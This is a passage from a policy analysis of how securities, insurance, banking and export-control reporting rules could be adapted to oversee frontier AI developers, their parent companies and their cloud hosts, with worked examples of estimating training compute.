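Strauss and colleagues propose adding AI to securities disclosure, as the SEC did with cybersecurity in 2023. The annual report would have a permanent section on how the company uses AI, who oversees it, how the company tests and monitors its systems, and what it depends on, including outside model providers or a single cloud vendor. Companies would label the main facts in a machine-readable format so that analysts could compare them. The 8-K would have a new item for material AI incidents. The SEC would first issue guidance with examples, such as a major model failure or the loss of an essential outside model.

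One advantage of the annual section is that it would apply to both firms in a partnership. Microsoft might have to explain its dependence on OpenAI in the same format that OpenAI, once listed, would use to explain its dependence on Microsoft. Analysts could then check the two accounts for contradictions. The SEC also has far more enforcement experience than any state AI office. In the 2024 financial year it brought 583 enforcement actions and obtained orders for $8.2 billion, though more than half of that came from a single cryptocurrency case.

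The plan has weaknesses as a safety measure. Strauss and colleagues chose business impact over dangerous capabilities as the trigger for reporting, because investors, courts and boards already understand it. OpenAI's Medicare breach might never have met that test, even if the company had been listed. A developer could also discover that its model can help make a biological weapon and have no incident to report until the discovery affected its operations, customers, compliance or results.

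Critics of more disclosure would add that existing rules already cover anything material, and that a new heading will attract more standard warnings. The experience with cybersecurity supports both sides. Strauss and colleagues think the SEC's 2023 rule produced faster and more comparable reports. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, earlier SEC guidance made companies write more about cyber risk, but researchers still disagree about whether the quality improved. Some evidence from climate reporting suggests that mandatory disclosure can change behaviour, although emissions are much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. After Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 percent relative to European peers, according to research cited by Saeri and colleagues.

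An annual section seems more promising than a new incident item. It could require parents and partners to describe their dependencies and oversight even in years when nothing went wrong. An incident item based on materiality would miss most of the events of 2026.

Unlisted companies would remain outside these rules. Since 2012, a company has generally been able to have up to 2,000 shareholders, up from 500, before it must start reporting, and an investment vehicle with many backers can count as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues want Congress to count the backers of such vehicles individually and limit how much a company can raise privately. Their case was stronger when Anthropic and xAI were also private, but the loophole would still help the next laboratory grow very large without publishing accounts.

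The SEC has not yet created a common format for AI disclosures. In 2025, its Investor Advisory Committee described American companies' AI disclosures as "uneven and inconsistent". In October 2026, Saeri and colleagues still found no framework that standardised what companies in general report about AI risk or where they report it.

### What a company must tell its insurers

Insurers can ask for information that a company would never publish. Before selling cover, an insurer can request test results, details of past incidents and the names of contractors, and it can refuse to sell if the answers are poor. A company that gives a bad answer may lose its cover.

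In the United States, state law governs most of what an applicant must tell an insurer. New York lets an insurer rescind a policy (treat it as if it had never existed) if the applicant misrepresented a fact and the insurer, knowing the truth, would have refused to issue that policy. Applicants there must generally answer questions truthfully but need not guess what else the insurer might want to know. California's insurance code requires each side to volunteer material facts that the other cannot discover for itself, and even an unintentional failure to do so can justify rescission.

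In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to rescind a cyber policy, alleging that its customer, an electronics manufacturer, had wrongly claimed to protect its systems with multi-factor authentication. Within weeks, the two sides agreed to rescind the policy. A developer that overstated how well it isolated its test environments could face a similar claim.

It is often unclear whose knowledge counts as the company's. American courts usually treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company, but many directors' and officers' insurance policies attribute only the knowledge of a few top executives to it. These policies also protect innocent directors from the consequences of a colleague's lie. Under such a policy, a subsidiary's head of safety could know of a serious problem without endangering the parent's cover.

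The UK's Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to make a "fair presentation of the risk" before the insurance contract begins. The business must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know or, failing that, enough to alert a prudent insurer that it should ask more. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision about whether to take the risk and on what terms, even if it would not matter to investors.

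The Act treats a company as knowing what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know. The company also ought to know whatever a reasonable search would reveal, and that search can extend to information held by others, such as its agents and anyone else the policy covers. A parent that buys one policy for its whole group should therefore ask the laboratory what it knows. A laboratory buying its own policy might have to ask its cloud host or an outside testing firm, depending on what is reasonable.

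The summer's incidents show how hard it could be to decide what counts as a "reasonable" search. Anthropic found its three break-ins within about a day of starting to search its test records in late July. If it had renewed a policy under UK law earlier that month, the insurer could have argued that a reasonable search would have found them. Anthropic could have replied that nobody had a reason to look at that point.

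The penalty for misinforming an insurer depends on the company's fault. If the company misled it deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can treat the policy as void and keep the premium. If the company made an honest mistake, the insurer can do what it would have done had it known the correct facts. Suppose a developer paid a $2 million premium, but the insurer would have charged $5 million had it known about earlier incidents. The insurer can then reduce a $100 million claim to $40 million. These penalties give the group a financial reason to collect information from its subsidiaries even if no safety law requires it.

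### Exclusions and the shortage of cover

An insurer has little reason to investigate a risk it doesn't cover. Bloomberg Law reports that by mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states for general liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage that a business causes to others. One insurer may file similar wording in many states, so the total doesn't measure how many customers have lost cover. But it suggests that insurers are moving quickly to exclude AI from ordinary policies.

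Some insurers sell separate AI cover, but its terms can be narrow. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude systems whose workings the customer cannot explain. The declaration requirement could aid disclosure, because the developer has to tell the insurer which models it runs and for what purpose. A new model in internal testing would presumably have no cover until the developer declared it. The exclusion for systems the customer cannot explain could apply to most frontier models, since Anthropic concedes that developers cannot fully control what their models produce.

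Insurance may not be available for the largest risks. Anthropic told investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity or expertise to insure a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. It added that it might not get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. It also warned in the summary of its risk factors that its "contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

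Sellers reported that Anthropic had promised some parties unlimited compensation for certain losses, that its directors' and officers' insurance was becoming more expensive, and that insurance had not fully covered its 1.5 billion dollar copyright settlement. Anthropic had 131.8 billion dollars in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it can bear a loss the size of that settlement without insurance. A company with that much money can also go without cover if it doesn't want to answer an insurer's questions.

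National Law Review compares the AI insurance market with the cyber insurance market. Older policies covered cyberattacks without mentioning them. Insurers then excluded cyberattacks, and a specialist market eventually developed. If AI insurance develops in the same way, specialist insurers may learn a lot about developers and make safer practices a condition of cover. To do so, they would need loss records, technical staff and customers who cannot easily go elsewhere, and they now have few of these.

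Even a well-informed insurer would concentrate on the losses it has promised to cover. If its limit is 500 million dollars, it pays the same for a disaster costing 1 billion as for one costing 500 billion, so it has most reason to prevent frequent, moderate accidents. It would also keep what it learns private unless the law or a contract required disclosure. An insurer that refused to cover a laboratory because of insecure test environments would have no general duty to warn the state, the laboratory's host or the organisations that the laboratory's models might break into.

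## How do insurance and bank regulators get risk reports from a whole group?

American insurance regulators require whoever controls an insurer to report once a year on risks anywhere in the group. The report, called Form F, is filed confidentially with one state. Banking regulators go further, because the Federal Reserve directly supervises the company at the top of a banking group and the largest groups must also file plans for how their failure would be handled. Both systems give regulators information that no AI law provides. But state regulators have found many Form F filings too thin to be very useful, and bank supervisors have known about serious problems without getting them fixed in time.

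### Why Form F exists

In 2008 American International Group (AIG) was one of the world's largest insurers. State regulators supervised its American insurance companies one at a time, but they did not supervise AIG Financial Products, a sister company that sold credit default swaps, contracts under which it would compensate banks if certain debts went bad. Those debts included tens of billions of dollars of mortgage-backed securities. As the securities lost value, the banks demanded collateral that AIG could not provide, and on 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. Government commitments to AIG eventually reached about $182 billion.

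Rodgers (2020), in *The Next Iteration of Holding Company Regulation*, recalled that state regulators felt they lacked the power to step in when another part of a group endangered an insurer. At the end of 2010, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes model laws for the states, revised its model act on insurance groups to require an enterprise risk report, known as Form F. Carrier Management (2013), a trade magazine, linked the revision to the AIG bailout in particular. Eleven states had adopted the report by mid-2013. It became part of the NAIC's accreditation standards for state regulators on 1 January 2016, according to the *Form F Implementation Guide* (NAIC, 2018).

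A group report might not have saved AIG, because AIG already had a supervisor for the whole group. It owned a savings bank, so the federal Office of Thrift Supervision was responsible for the parent company, but that agency failed to stop the swaps business in time. AIG's state-supervised life insurers also lost billions on mortgage securities that they had bought with cash from lending out other investments.

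### What Form F asks for

The NAIC's *Insurance Holding Company System Regulatory Act* (2021) requires the ultimate controlling person of each registered insurer to submit a report identifying the material risks in the group that could pose enterprise risk to the insurer. This duty applies even if the controlling person is a company that mainly makes cars.

The filer has to report "to the best of its knowledge and belief", so it must include what it knows but does not guarantee that the list is complete. The model act does not specify how hard the filer has to look. The UK rule for businesses buying insurance is stricter, because it treats a business as knowing whatever a reasonable search would have revealed.

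The form itself, in the NAIC's *Insurance Holding Company System Model Regulation with Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2011), lists ten areas:

- material developments in strategy, internal audit findings, compliance or risk management;
- purchases, sales and reorganisations of insurers in the group;
- changes in shareholdings of 10 percent or more;
- investigations, regulatory action and lawsuits;
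- the group's business plan and its strategy for the next 12 months;
- concerns raised by a supervisory college, a forum in which the regulators of an international group cooperate;
- the group's capital and how the group distributes it;
- actual or possible downgrades by credit rating agencies;
- guarantees given by the parent, and where the cash would come from if it had to pay;
- anything else that senior management thinks could harm the group.

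An AI regulator would learn a lot from asking the same questions, but no state AI law requires a developer's parent company to report its internal audit findings or plans for the coming year.

Suppose an insurer's parent has guaranteed 2 billion dollars of debt owed by a sister property company but holds only 300 million in cash. The insurer's own accounts may look healthy. Form F should disclose the guarantee and explain where the money would come from, and the regulator may suspect that the parent intends to take it from the insurer. An insurer must give the regulator 30 days' notice before paying an unusually large dividend, so the regulator has time to refuse.

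The form also makes it easy to disclose very little. A listed parent may attach its latest filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission if it identifies the passages that answer each item. A parent that discloses nothing need only state that, to the best of its knowledge and belief, it has identified no enterprise risk to disclose.

A large group files Form F only with its lead state, even if it owns insurers in dozens of states. That state's commissioner may share the filing with another state only if the other state has similar secrecy laws and agrees in writing not to disclose it. The public cannot obtain the filing under open-records laws, and private litigants cannot use it as evidence.

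Besides reading the report, the regulator can examine the insurer's affiliates to assess the risk they pose. It can also order the insurer to produce information that someone else holds, if the insurer has a contractual or legal right to obtain it. An insurer that cannot get the information must explain why and name whoever has it. If the regulator finds the explanation baseless, it can impose a daily fine or suspend the insurer's licence. Members of the group must also give the insurer whatever it reasonably needs to comply with the act.

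States have adapted the model. The Illinois Department of Insurance's *Form F* adds that answers should suit the "nature, scale and complexity" of the group. The Texas Insurance Code's *Enterprise Risk Report* provision generally exempts the controller of an insurer from filing if the insurer operates only in Texas and collects less than $300 million in annual premiums. The exemption does not apply if the insurer falls short of its capital standards or is otherwise in a hazardous condition.

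Texas also exempts a charitable foundation if it has controlled an insurer since 1991 or earlier, and that insurer dates from before 1910 and had an insurance subsidiary on 1 September 2011. These conditions are so specific that lawmakers probably had a single company in mind. Nonprofit bodies have a good deal of power over both OpenAI and Anthropic, so an AI law would need to settle whether they must report too.

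### Who counts as being in control

Unlike the state AI laws, insurance and banking law have tests for who controls a company. In its model act, the NAIC presumes that anyone with 10 percent or more of a company's votes controls it. New York's insurance law, as published on FindLaw, has the same presumption.

An investor can rebut the presumption of control by filing a disclaimer, but the disclaimer must describe all its material relationships with the insurer. It takes effect unless the regulator rejects it within 30 days. The regulator can also find, after a hearing, that someone with less than 10 percent is in control.

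The control test excludes power that comes from "a commercial contract for goods or nonmanagement services". A cloud firm could therefore have enough leverage to stop an AI laboratory's research without controlling the laboratory under this test, if all its power came from a hosting contract.

The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 sets a higher threshold. A company controls a bank if it has 25 percent or more of any class of voting shares or can choose a majority of the directors. Below 25 percent, the Fed can still find that an investor has a "controlling influence." This second test matters because investors often keep their stakes just under the threshold.

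Under rules it adopted in 2020, the Fed judges an investor's influence over a company by looking at shares, board seats, shared executives, contractual rights and how much business the two do together. For example, it presumes that an investor with 10 percent of the votes is in control if business between the two makes up 5 percent or more of the company's yearly revenue or expenses. At 15 percent of the votes, the threshold drops to 2 percent. The insurance test, by contrast, leaves out ordinary commercial contracts.

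The table shows how both tests apply to Anthropic and to the earlier example, in which cloud firm C owned 27 percent of laboratory L. We assume that C's shares carry votes.

| Holder | Insurance test | Banking test |
|---|---|---|
| C, with 27 percent of L | Presumed to control L, but may rebut this | Controls L |
| Anthropic's founders, with 50.1 percent of general votes through their company | Presumed to control Anthropic | Control Anthropic |
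| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of seven directors | Probably controls Anthropic | Controls Anthropic |
| Amazon and Google, with about 14 percent each of Anthropic in non-voting shares | No presumption of control | No presumption of control |

Bank law allows a company to have more than one controller, so regulators taking the same approach to Anthropic could require both its trust and its founders to report.

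Neither test covers Amazon or Google, because their shares in Anthropic do not carry votes. If Amazon's shares carried votes, its cloud business with Anthropic would very probably be large enough for the Fed to presume control. Under the Fed's rules, non-voting shares matter mainly once an investor owns a third of a company's total equity, and Amazon would own only 23.8 percent even if all its notes converted. The insurance test counts non-voting shares as voting shares if the holder could convert them into voting shares. Copying either test into an AI law would help with parent companies and founders but would not cover Anthropic's most important partners.

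### The Own Risk and Solvency Assessment

Larger insurers also file an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA), in which they analyse their risks and whether they have enough capital to cover them. The NAIC's guidance manual (2022) exempts an insurer if it collects less than $500 million a year in premiums and its group collects less than $1 billion. Other insurers must do the assessment at least once a year and send a confidential summary to their lead state.

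The first part of the summary explains how the insurer manages risk. It covers who is responsible, how staff identify risks, how much risk the company is willing to take and what limits follow from that. In the second part, the insurer estimates how much each material risk could cost it in normal conditions and under stress. The third part compares the whole group's capital with what it needs, now and over its business plan.

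An insurer might simulate 1,000 possible versions of the next year and rank them by loss. Suppose the tenth-worst loss is $900 million and the ten worst losses average $1.4 billion. The first figure is roughly the insurer's "value at risk" at the 99 percent level, because only about one year in a hundred should be worse. If the insurer has $1.2 billion in capital, it could cover the first figure but not the second. The manual allows either measure, so the choice can affect how safe the insurer looks.

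The NAIC does not prescribe a standard set of stress conditions. It expects the summary to be consistent with what the insurer tells its senior management or board, which should discourage companies from writing it purely for the regulator. The chief risk officer, or another executive responsible for risk management, must sign a statement that the company applies the process it describes and that the board or one of its committees has received the summary.

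Letting each company choose its own methods makes the assessments harder to compare. In 2026 regulators proposed that insurers show how much capital they allocate to each material risk. Two trade associations objected in the papers for the NAIC's *Joint Meeting of the Group Solvency Issues (E) Working Group* (2026). The American Council of Life Insurers called the allocation "an artificial exercise" for companies that plan their capital as a whole. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) argued that a key benefit of the assessment was "the 'Own' part". Frontier AI laws have the same tension, since each developer writes its own safety framework.

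### Bank holding companies and their plans for failure

A company needs the Fed's approval to take control of a bank. Once it has control, the Fed supervises the group as a whole. Larger holding companies file consolidated accounts every quarter, and the Fed can examine the parent and demand reports from it and its other subsidiaries. The parent must also be ready to support its bank financially. The Fed has direct authority over the parent, which makes the group's decisions, while an insurance regulator has to work mainly through the insurer.

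After the 2008 crisis, Congress required the largest banking groups to write resolution plans, often called living wills. In its plan, a group explains how it could go through bankruptcy without a public rescue or serious damage to the financial system. It has to identify its critical operations, the services its subsidiaries share and the cash each subsidiary would need. The group publishes one part of the plan and gives the rest in confidence to the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits.

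If both agencies find a plan deficient, the bank has to correct it by a deadline. If it doesn't, the agencies can restrict its growth or activities, require it to hold more capital and, after two more years, order it to sell parts of its business.

In April 2016 the agencies rejected the plans of five banks, including Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, and gave them until 1 October to correct them. Four did, but Wells Fargo still had not dealt adequately with the complexity of its legal structure or with keeping shared services running in a crisis. In December the agencies barred it from setting up new international banking entities or buying non-bank subsidiaries, and threatened to cap the size of its existing non-bank businesses if it missed a second deadline in March. Wells Fargo revised its plan, and the agencies lifted the restrictions in April 2017.

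The threat led Wells Fargo to produce a plan that the agencies accepted within a year of the first rejection, but nobody knows whether it would work in a real bankruptcy. The plan also covered only one kind of risk. During the same months, Wells Fargo faced a scandal over millions of accounts that staff may have opened without customers' permission, a problem that resolution planning was never meant to detect.

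Requiring two agencies to agree can weaken the process. In June 2024 the FDIC judged a weakness in Citigroup's plan to be a deficiency, while the Fed considered it only a "shortcoming". Because they disagreed, Citigroup received the milder finding.

### What regulators thought of the filings

State regulators were unimpressed by Form F in its first years. In the NAIC's *Form F Effectiveness Survey Results* (2016), only three of 36 jurisdictions considered the process effective or very effective. Another 21 considered it somewhat effective, ten considered it ineffective, and two had not yet received a filing. Eight said they rarely used the reports and did not find them valuable.

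Many parent companies answered "None" to every item. Some listed generic risks that any insurer might face, and many larger groups referred to public documents. Many filings also contained little or nothing about the businesses outside insurance, even though the form was created mainly to cover them. One regulator asked the NAIC to make companies copy out the questions, to prevent filings that read only "a) None; b) None; c) None".

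The wording of the rule was partly to blame. An enterprise risk is one likely to cause material harm "if not remedied promptly", and some companies concluded that they could leave out any risk they already had under control. Twenty regulators said this definition was clear enough, and 16 said it wasn't. A parent in AIG's position could have honestly believed that its swaps were safe and reported nothing.

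Two years later, the NAIC staff paper *Comparison of Form F and ORSA Reporting Requirements* (2018) found much the same problems. It concluded that the filings did not appear to be fulfilling their purpose adequately. Companies reported few risks even when regulators already knew of significant exposures. Although the filings were confidential, companies often disclosed nothing in them that was not already public.

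Regulators found the ORSA much more informative than Form F, but it rarely covered the whole group. Most insurers prepared it only for the insurance companies, so it usually left out the parent and other businesses that Form F was meant to cover. In its 2022 manual, the NAIC tries to close this gap by asking for the ORSA to cover any non-insurance operations that present material and relevant risks to the insurer.

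The NAIC also published its guide to Form F in 2018. According to the American Academy of Actuaries (2018), the guide is non-binding and cautions companies against claiming to have no enterprise risks. It also describes when a company might ask for a waiver, for example when its ORSA already covers all enterprise risks up to the ultimate controlling person.

The industry's main complaint is that Form F costs too much for what it adds. Rodgers, writing for NAMIC, called it redundant for large groups, which already file an ORSA, and a substantial burden for small ones, which may have no risk managers or economists. NAMIC wanted to exempt insurers with less than 500 million dollars in annual premiums. Rodgers also warned that an incomplete answer could create liability and that a very full one could lead to an unnecessary examination.

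His argument about large groups is weaker than his argument about small ones. If regulators had excused every company that filed an ORSA, they would have lost the only report that was supposed to cover the parent. The waiver in the NAIC's guide is better than a blanket exemption because it depends on what the other report covers. The dilemma is real and probably helps explain the many answers of "None".

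Some filings improved after regulators discussed them with the companies. This is modest evidence that a report becomes useful when someone reads it, asks questions and expects a better one next year. Outsiders cannot tell how often Form F has led a regulator to prevent a failure, because the filings and most of the conversations about them are confidential.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

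Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The Fed's own review, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr, reported that the bank and its parent had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

The bank's internal reports had also shown it exceeding its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. When its models showed too much risk, managers changed the assumptions and left the investments largely as they were. Supervisors had seen weaknesses in how the bank managed this risk but were slow to treat them as urgent. An annual report from the parent would probably have repeated what the Fed already knew, or included the more reassuring results from the changed assumptions.

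Credit Suisse was a much larger international group. Between 2018 and 2022, the Swiss regulator, FINMA, carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank and identified 382 points on which it needed to act, 113 of which FINMA rated as high or critical risks. The bank had also prepared plans for its own failure. But when depositors fled in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS instead of using the resolution plan. FINMA later asked for stronger powers, including the power to fine banks and a system for holding named senior managers responsible.

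These cases are a poor basis for judging reporting in general, because the public learns about failures but not about the problems that supervisors quietly fix. In both cases, however, the supervisor knew about serious weaknesses for years and the bank was still able to delay or avoid correcting them, so the problem was not a lack of information.

### Where AI differs

Because an insurer needs a licence, the state also has power over its parent. A company that wants to buy an insurer must apply for approval and agree in its application to file Form F for as long as it controls the insurer. It must also acknowledge that its subsidiaries will answer the regulator's questions about enterprise risk. California, New York and Illinois do not license frontier developers in this way, so a company can buy a laboratory without making any commitments to an AI regulator.

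Insurers can also measure many of their risks. They have decades of data on storms, deaths and car accidents, and regulators have agreed formulas for the capital a company needs. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes caused by their models, so a developer's estimate of its one-in-a-hundred-year loss would mostly be a guess. A developer could still report the risk in words. Under the ORSA manual, insurers can do this when no good method exists for measuring a risk, as with some operational and reputational risks. But a regulator would find it harder to challenge a developer's description than an insurer's figures.

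The reports also serve a different purpose. Insurance regulators protect policyholders largely by making sure the insurer can pay its claims, so it makes sense for them to ask what could damage its finances. If lawmakers copied the definition of enterprise risk into an AI law unchanged, regulators would learn about the group's debts and lawsuits but might not learn about a model that could help someone make a weapon.

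Insurance and bank regulators employ specialists who examine companies regularly and can recognize a reasonable answer. According to Rodgers, full insurance examinations take place every three to five years, with continuing analysis in between. Under the model act, a state can also hire actuaries, accountants and other experts for an examination and charge the insurer for their work. The California office that receives developers' summaries has no power under SB 53 to inspect a laboratory or its parent company.

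New York is the closest to being equipped for group-wide reporting of AI risks, because its AI office is part of the state's banking and insurance regulator. The regulator's staff have experience with group reports and with parent companies that answer "None", but the regulator would still need to hire people who understand frontier models.

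## Should cloud and compute suppliers report on the developers they serve?

A cloud host could report who is renting a large number of AI chips, for how long, and roughly how much computing they have done, but usually not what the resulting model can do. As of December 2026, no American law appears to require either kind of report about an American developer.

Insurance and banking law would not treat most hosts as controlling the developers they serve, so a duty on hosts to report on developers would have to come from rules written for suppliers. Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union already have such rules, but those rules cover a supplier's own reliability, not its customers.

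### What a host can see

Much of what a cloud provider knows about the developers it serves is in its ordinary business records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sorts this information into five levels, based partly on six interviews with large and small cloud firms.

| Information | Does the host already collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
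| Type of hardware and hours of use, for billing | Yes | Hardly |
| Power consumption and traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each machine's chips and memory are | Some hosts do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | No, because hosts design their services to keep this private | Not applicable |

A host can often infer from these records that a customer is training a large model, because such training uses tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, and the chips exchange data in regular patterns with little traffic to the outside internet. In tests on over 3,000 jobs, software using such measurements distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used only the power draw of a single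 Nvidia chip to distinguish training from running a finished model and from non-AI work. They were right 97 percent of the time, including on models the software had not seen.

Neither result shows how well a host would do with a real customer's cluster of 50,000 chips. Even 95 percent accuracy could be too low. With a 5 percent error rate, a host that checked 1,000 large jobs, ten of them frontier training runs, would find nine or ten of the runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. Customers might also try to hide their training, and researchers have not systematically tested these methods against customers who do, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The precision of the numbers that the chips process is an unreliable clue to whether they are training a model, because some developers train large models at low precision, as *Mechanisms to Verify International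 Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out.

Hosts see some security events too. They guard the buildings, the hardware and the outer network, while customers protect their own data and control staff access. A host might therefore spot intruders tampering with its servers but miss a thief who logs in with a stolen employee password. Hosts also measure the data leaving a cluster, but a copy of a model's weights could be small enough to go unnoticed in a busy customer's normal traffic. Heim and colleagues thought that good practice by both hosts and customers would stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

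### Estimating training compute

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula a host would use. The formula multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the seconds they were active and their utilisation (the share of peak speed they reached in practice).

Suppose a customer rents 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40 percent utilisation, the estimate is:

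40,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 × 0.40 ≈ 1.24 × 10^26 operations

This is above California's threshold of 10^26. But the host may not know the utilisation, the precision or how the customer divided its time between jobs, and each of these can change whether the threshold is exceeded.

| Assumption | Estimate for the largest training run |
|---|---|
| 40 percent utilisation, one run | 1.24 × 10^26 |
| 30 percent utilisation | 0.93 × 10^26 |
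| 50 percent utilisation | 1.56 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit precision, which doubles the chips' peak speed | 2.49 × 10^26 |
| Half the computing went on other work | 0.62 × 10^26 |

The highest figure is four times the lowest, and two of the five fall below the threshold. Specialists can also disagree widely. Heim and colleagues estimated that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. At the chip speed used here, that cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so they may have assumed a slower chip.

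A host can reduce the error by measuring utilisation instead of assuming it, and by checking the result against the hours it billed. It will still struggle to tell one large run from several smaller ones. The customer's total compute on the host's machines is an upper limit for any single run there, so the host can say with more confidence that a run stayed below the threshold than that one crossed it.

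Using two hosts also hides a run's true size. If the customer in the example split its chips equally between two cloud firms, each would see 0.62 × 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues recommend that hosts estimate the rate of computing as well as the total, because a customer computing at the speed of a frontier training run would stand out even if it switched hosts halfway through.

### Proposals since 2024

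In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud firms check the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the firms would also have had to report any transaction they knew could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. "Knowledge" included being aware of a high probability, so a firm could not have escaped the duty by deliberately not looking. The proposal did not cover American customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists the proposal as not enacted, and it does not appear to have become final since.

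In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, proposed quarterly reports on models and computing clusters. A company would have had to report if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. It would also have had to report acquiring or building a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second.

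That is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. At 40 percent utilisation, such a cluster would pass 10^26 operations in 29 days. The 40,000-chip cluster in the example would have been too small to report, although its user would have had to report the model. The proposal does not appear to have become final either, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order it depended on.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed the same month, used a similar cluster threshold but would have given operators more duties. Before renting out enough computing to train a covered model, an operator would have had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to log when and from where the customer connected, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's models promptly.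 Operators would not have reported to the state routinely, but the attorney general could have asked for the records. SB 53 left out all of these duties.

Heim and colleagues made the fullest scholarly case for giving hosts such a role. They compared hosts to banks and airlines, which already keep records, check identities and refuse some customers on the state's behalf. A host could secure the machines, keep records, verify what customers claim and enforce the rules by denying access. For verification, they suggested that the customer first declare what it is using the machines for. The host would then compare the declaration with its measurements and follow up if the two differed. They also wanted the government to extend the Commerce Department's approach to American customers at frontier scale.

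Later proposals differ mainly in how much hosts would have to do. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that hosts report each customer's total computing to BIS twice a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have hosts report suspicious activity and refuse large amounts of computing to anyone without verification, as part of a system that could pause AI development. Hosts could comply with the first proposal using little more than billing records, but the second would require them to judge their customers, with much greater consequences if they were wrong.

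### What is in force in December 2026

The United States now has a rule on who rents advanced chips, but it is aimed at China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre provides a significant amount of computing to a company that is based, or has its ultimate parent, in China or another restricted country.

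The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. About 760 H100s would reach it. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips would need around ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers customers much too small to train a frontier model.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule requires a chip supplier to find out how a data centre checks the companies it serves, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The rule also covers a customer outside China that trains models for a Chinese company. An AI law for corporate groups could use a similar presumption, so that a parent or host could not benefit from the developer's ignorance by refusing to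 answer.

The government routinely receives only some of this information. American-headquartered companies can receive chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without a licence, but the exporter must file monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A supplier relying on an exception for product-recommendation systems must give BIS the customer's name, the amount of computing and the checks it made. These reports could help BIS find smuggled chips or hidden Chinese customers, but BIS would not learn from them that an American developer had started a large training run in the United States.

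BIS may also change the rule or have to defend it. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS said that export controls did not cover the service of providing computing capacity (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). It had also supported a bill to give it the power to control remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

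The European Union requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report on their energy performance. These reports give officials an idea of how large a site is, but not of who is using it or for what purpose.

### How financial regulators reach suppliers

Banks also run essential systems on other companies' machines. Regulators can supervise those companies directly or require banks' contracts with them to include certain terms.

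The EU does both under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. European authorities designate suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system. They can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them and recommend changes. They can fine a supplier that does not cooperate with their inquiries up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The authorities have designated 19 suppliers, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). The 19 include the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

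On 13 July 2026, Britain designated the first companies under its critical third parties regime: Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. They must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). All four belong to groups that rent computing power to frontier developers, but the regulators oversee only their services to the financial sector. If a fault stopped both a bank's payments and a developer's training run, the supplier would have to report it because of its effect on the bank.

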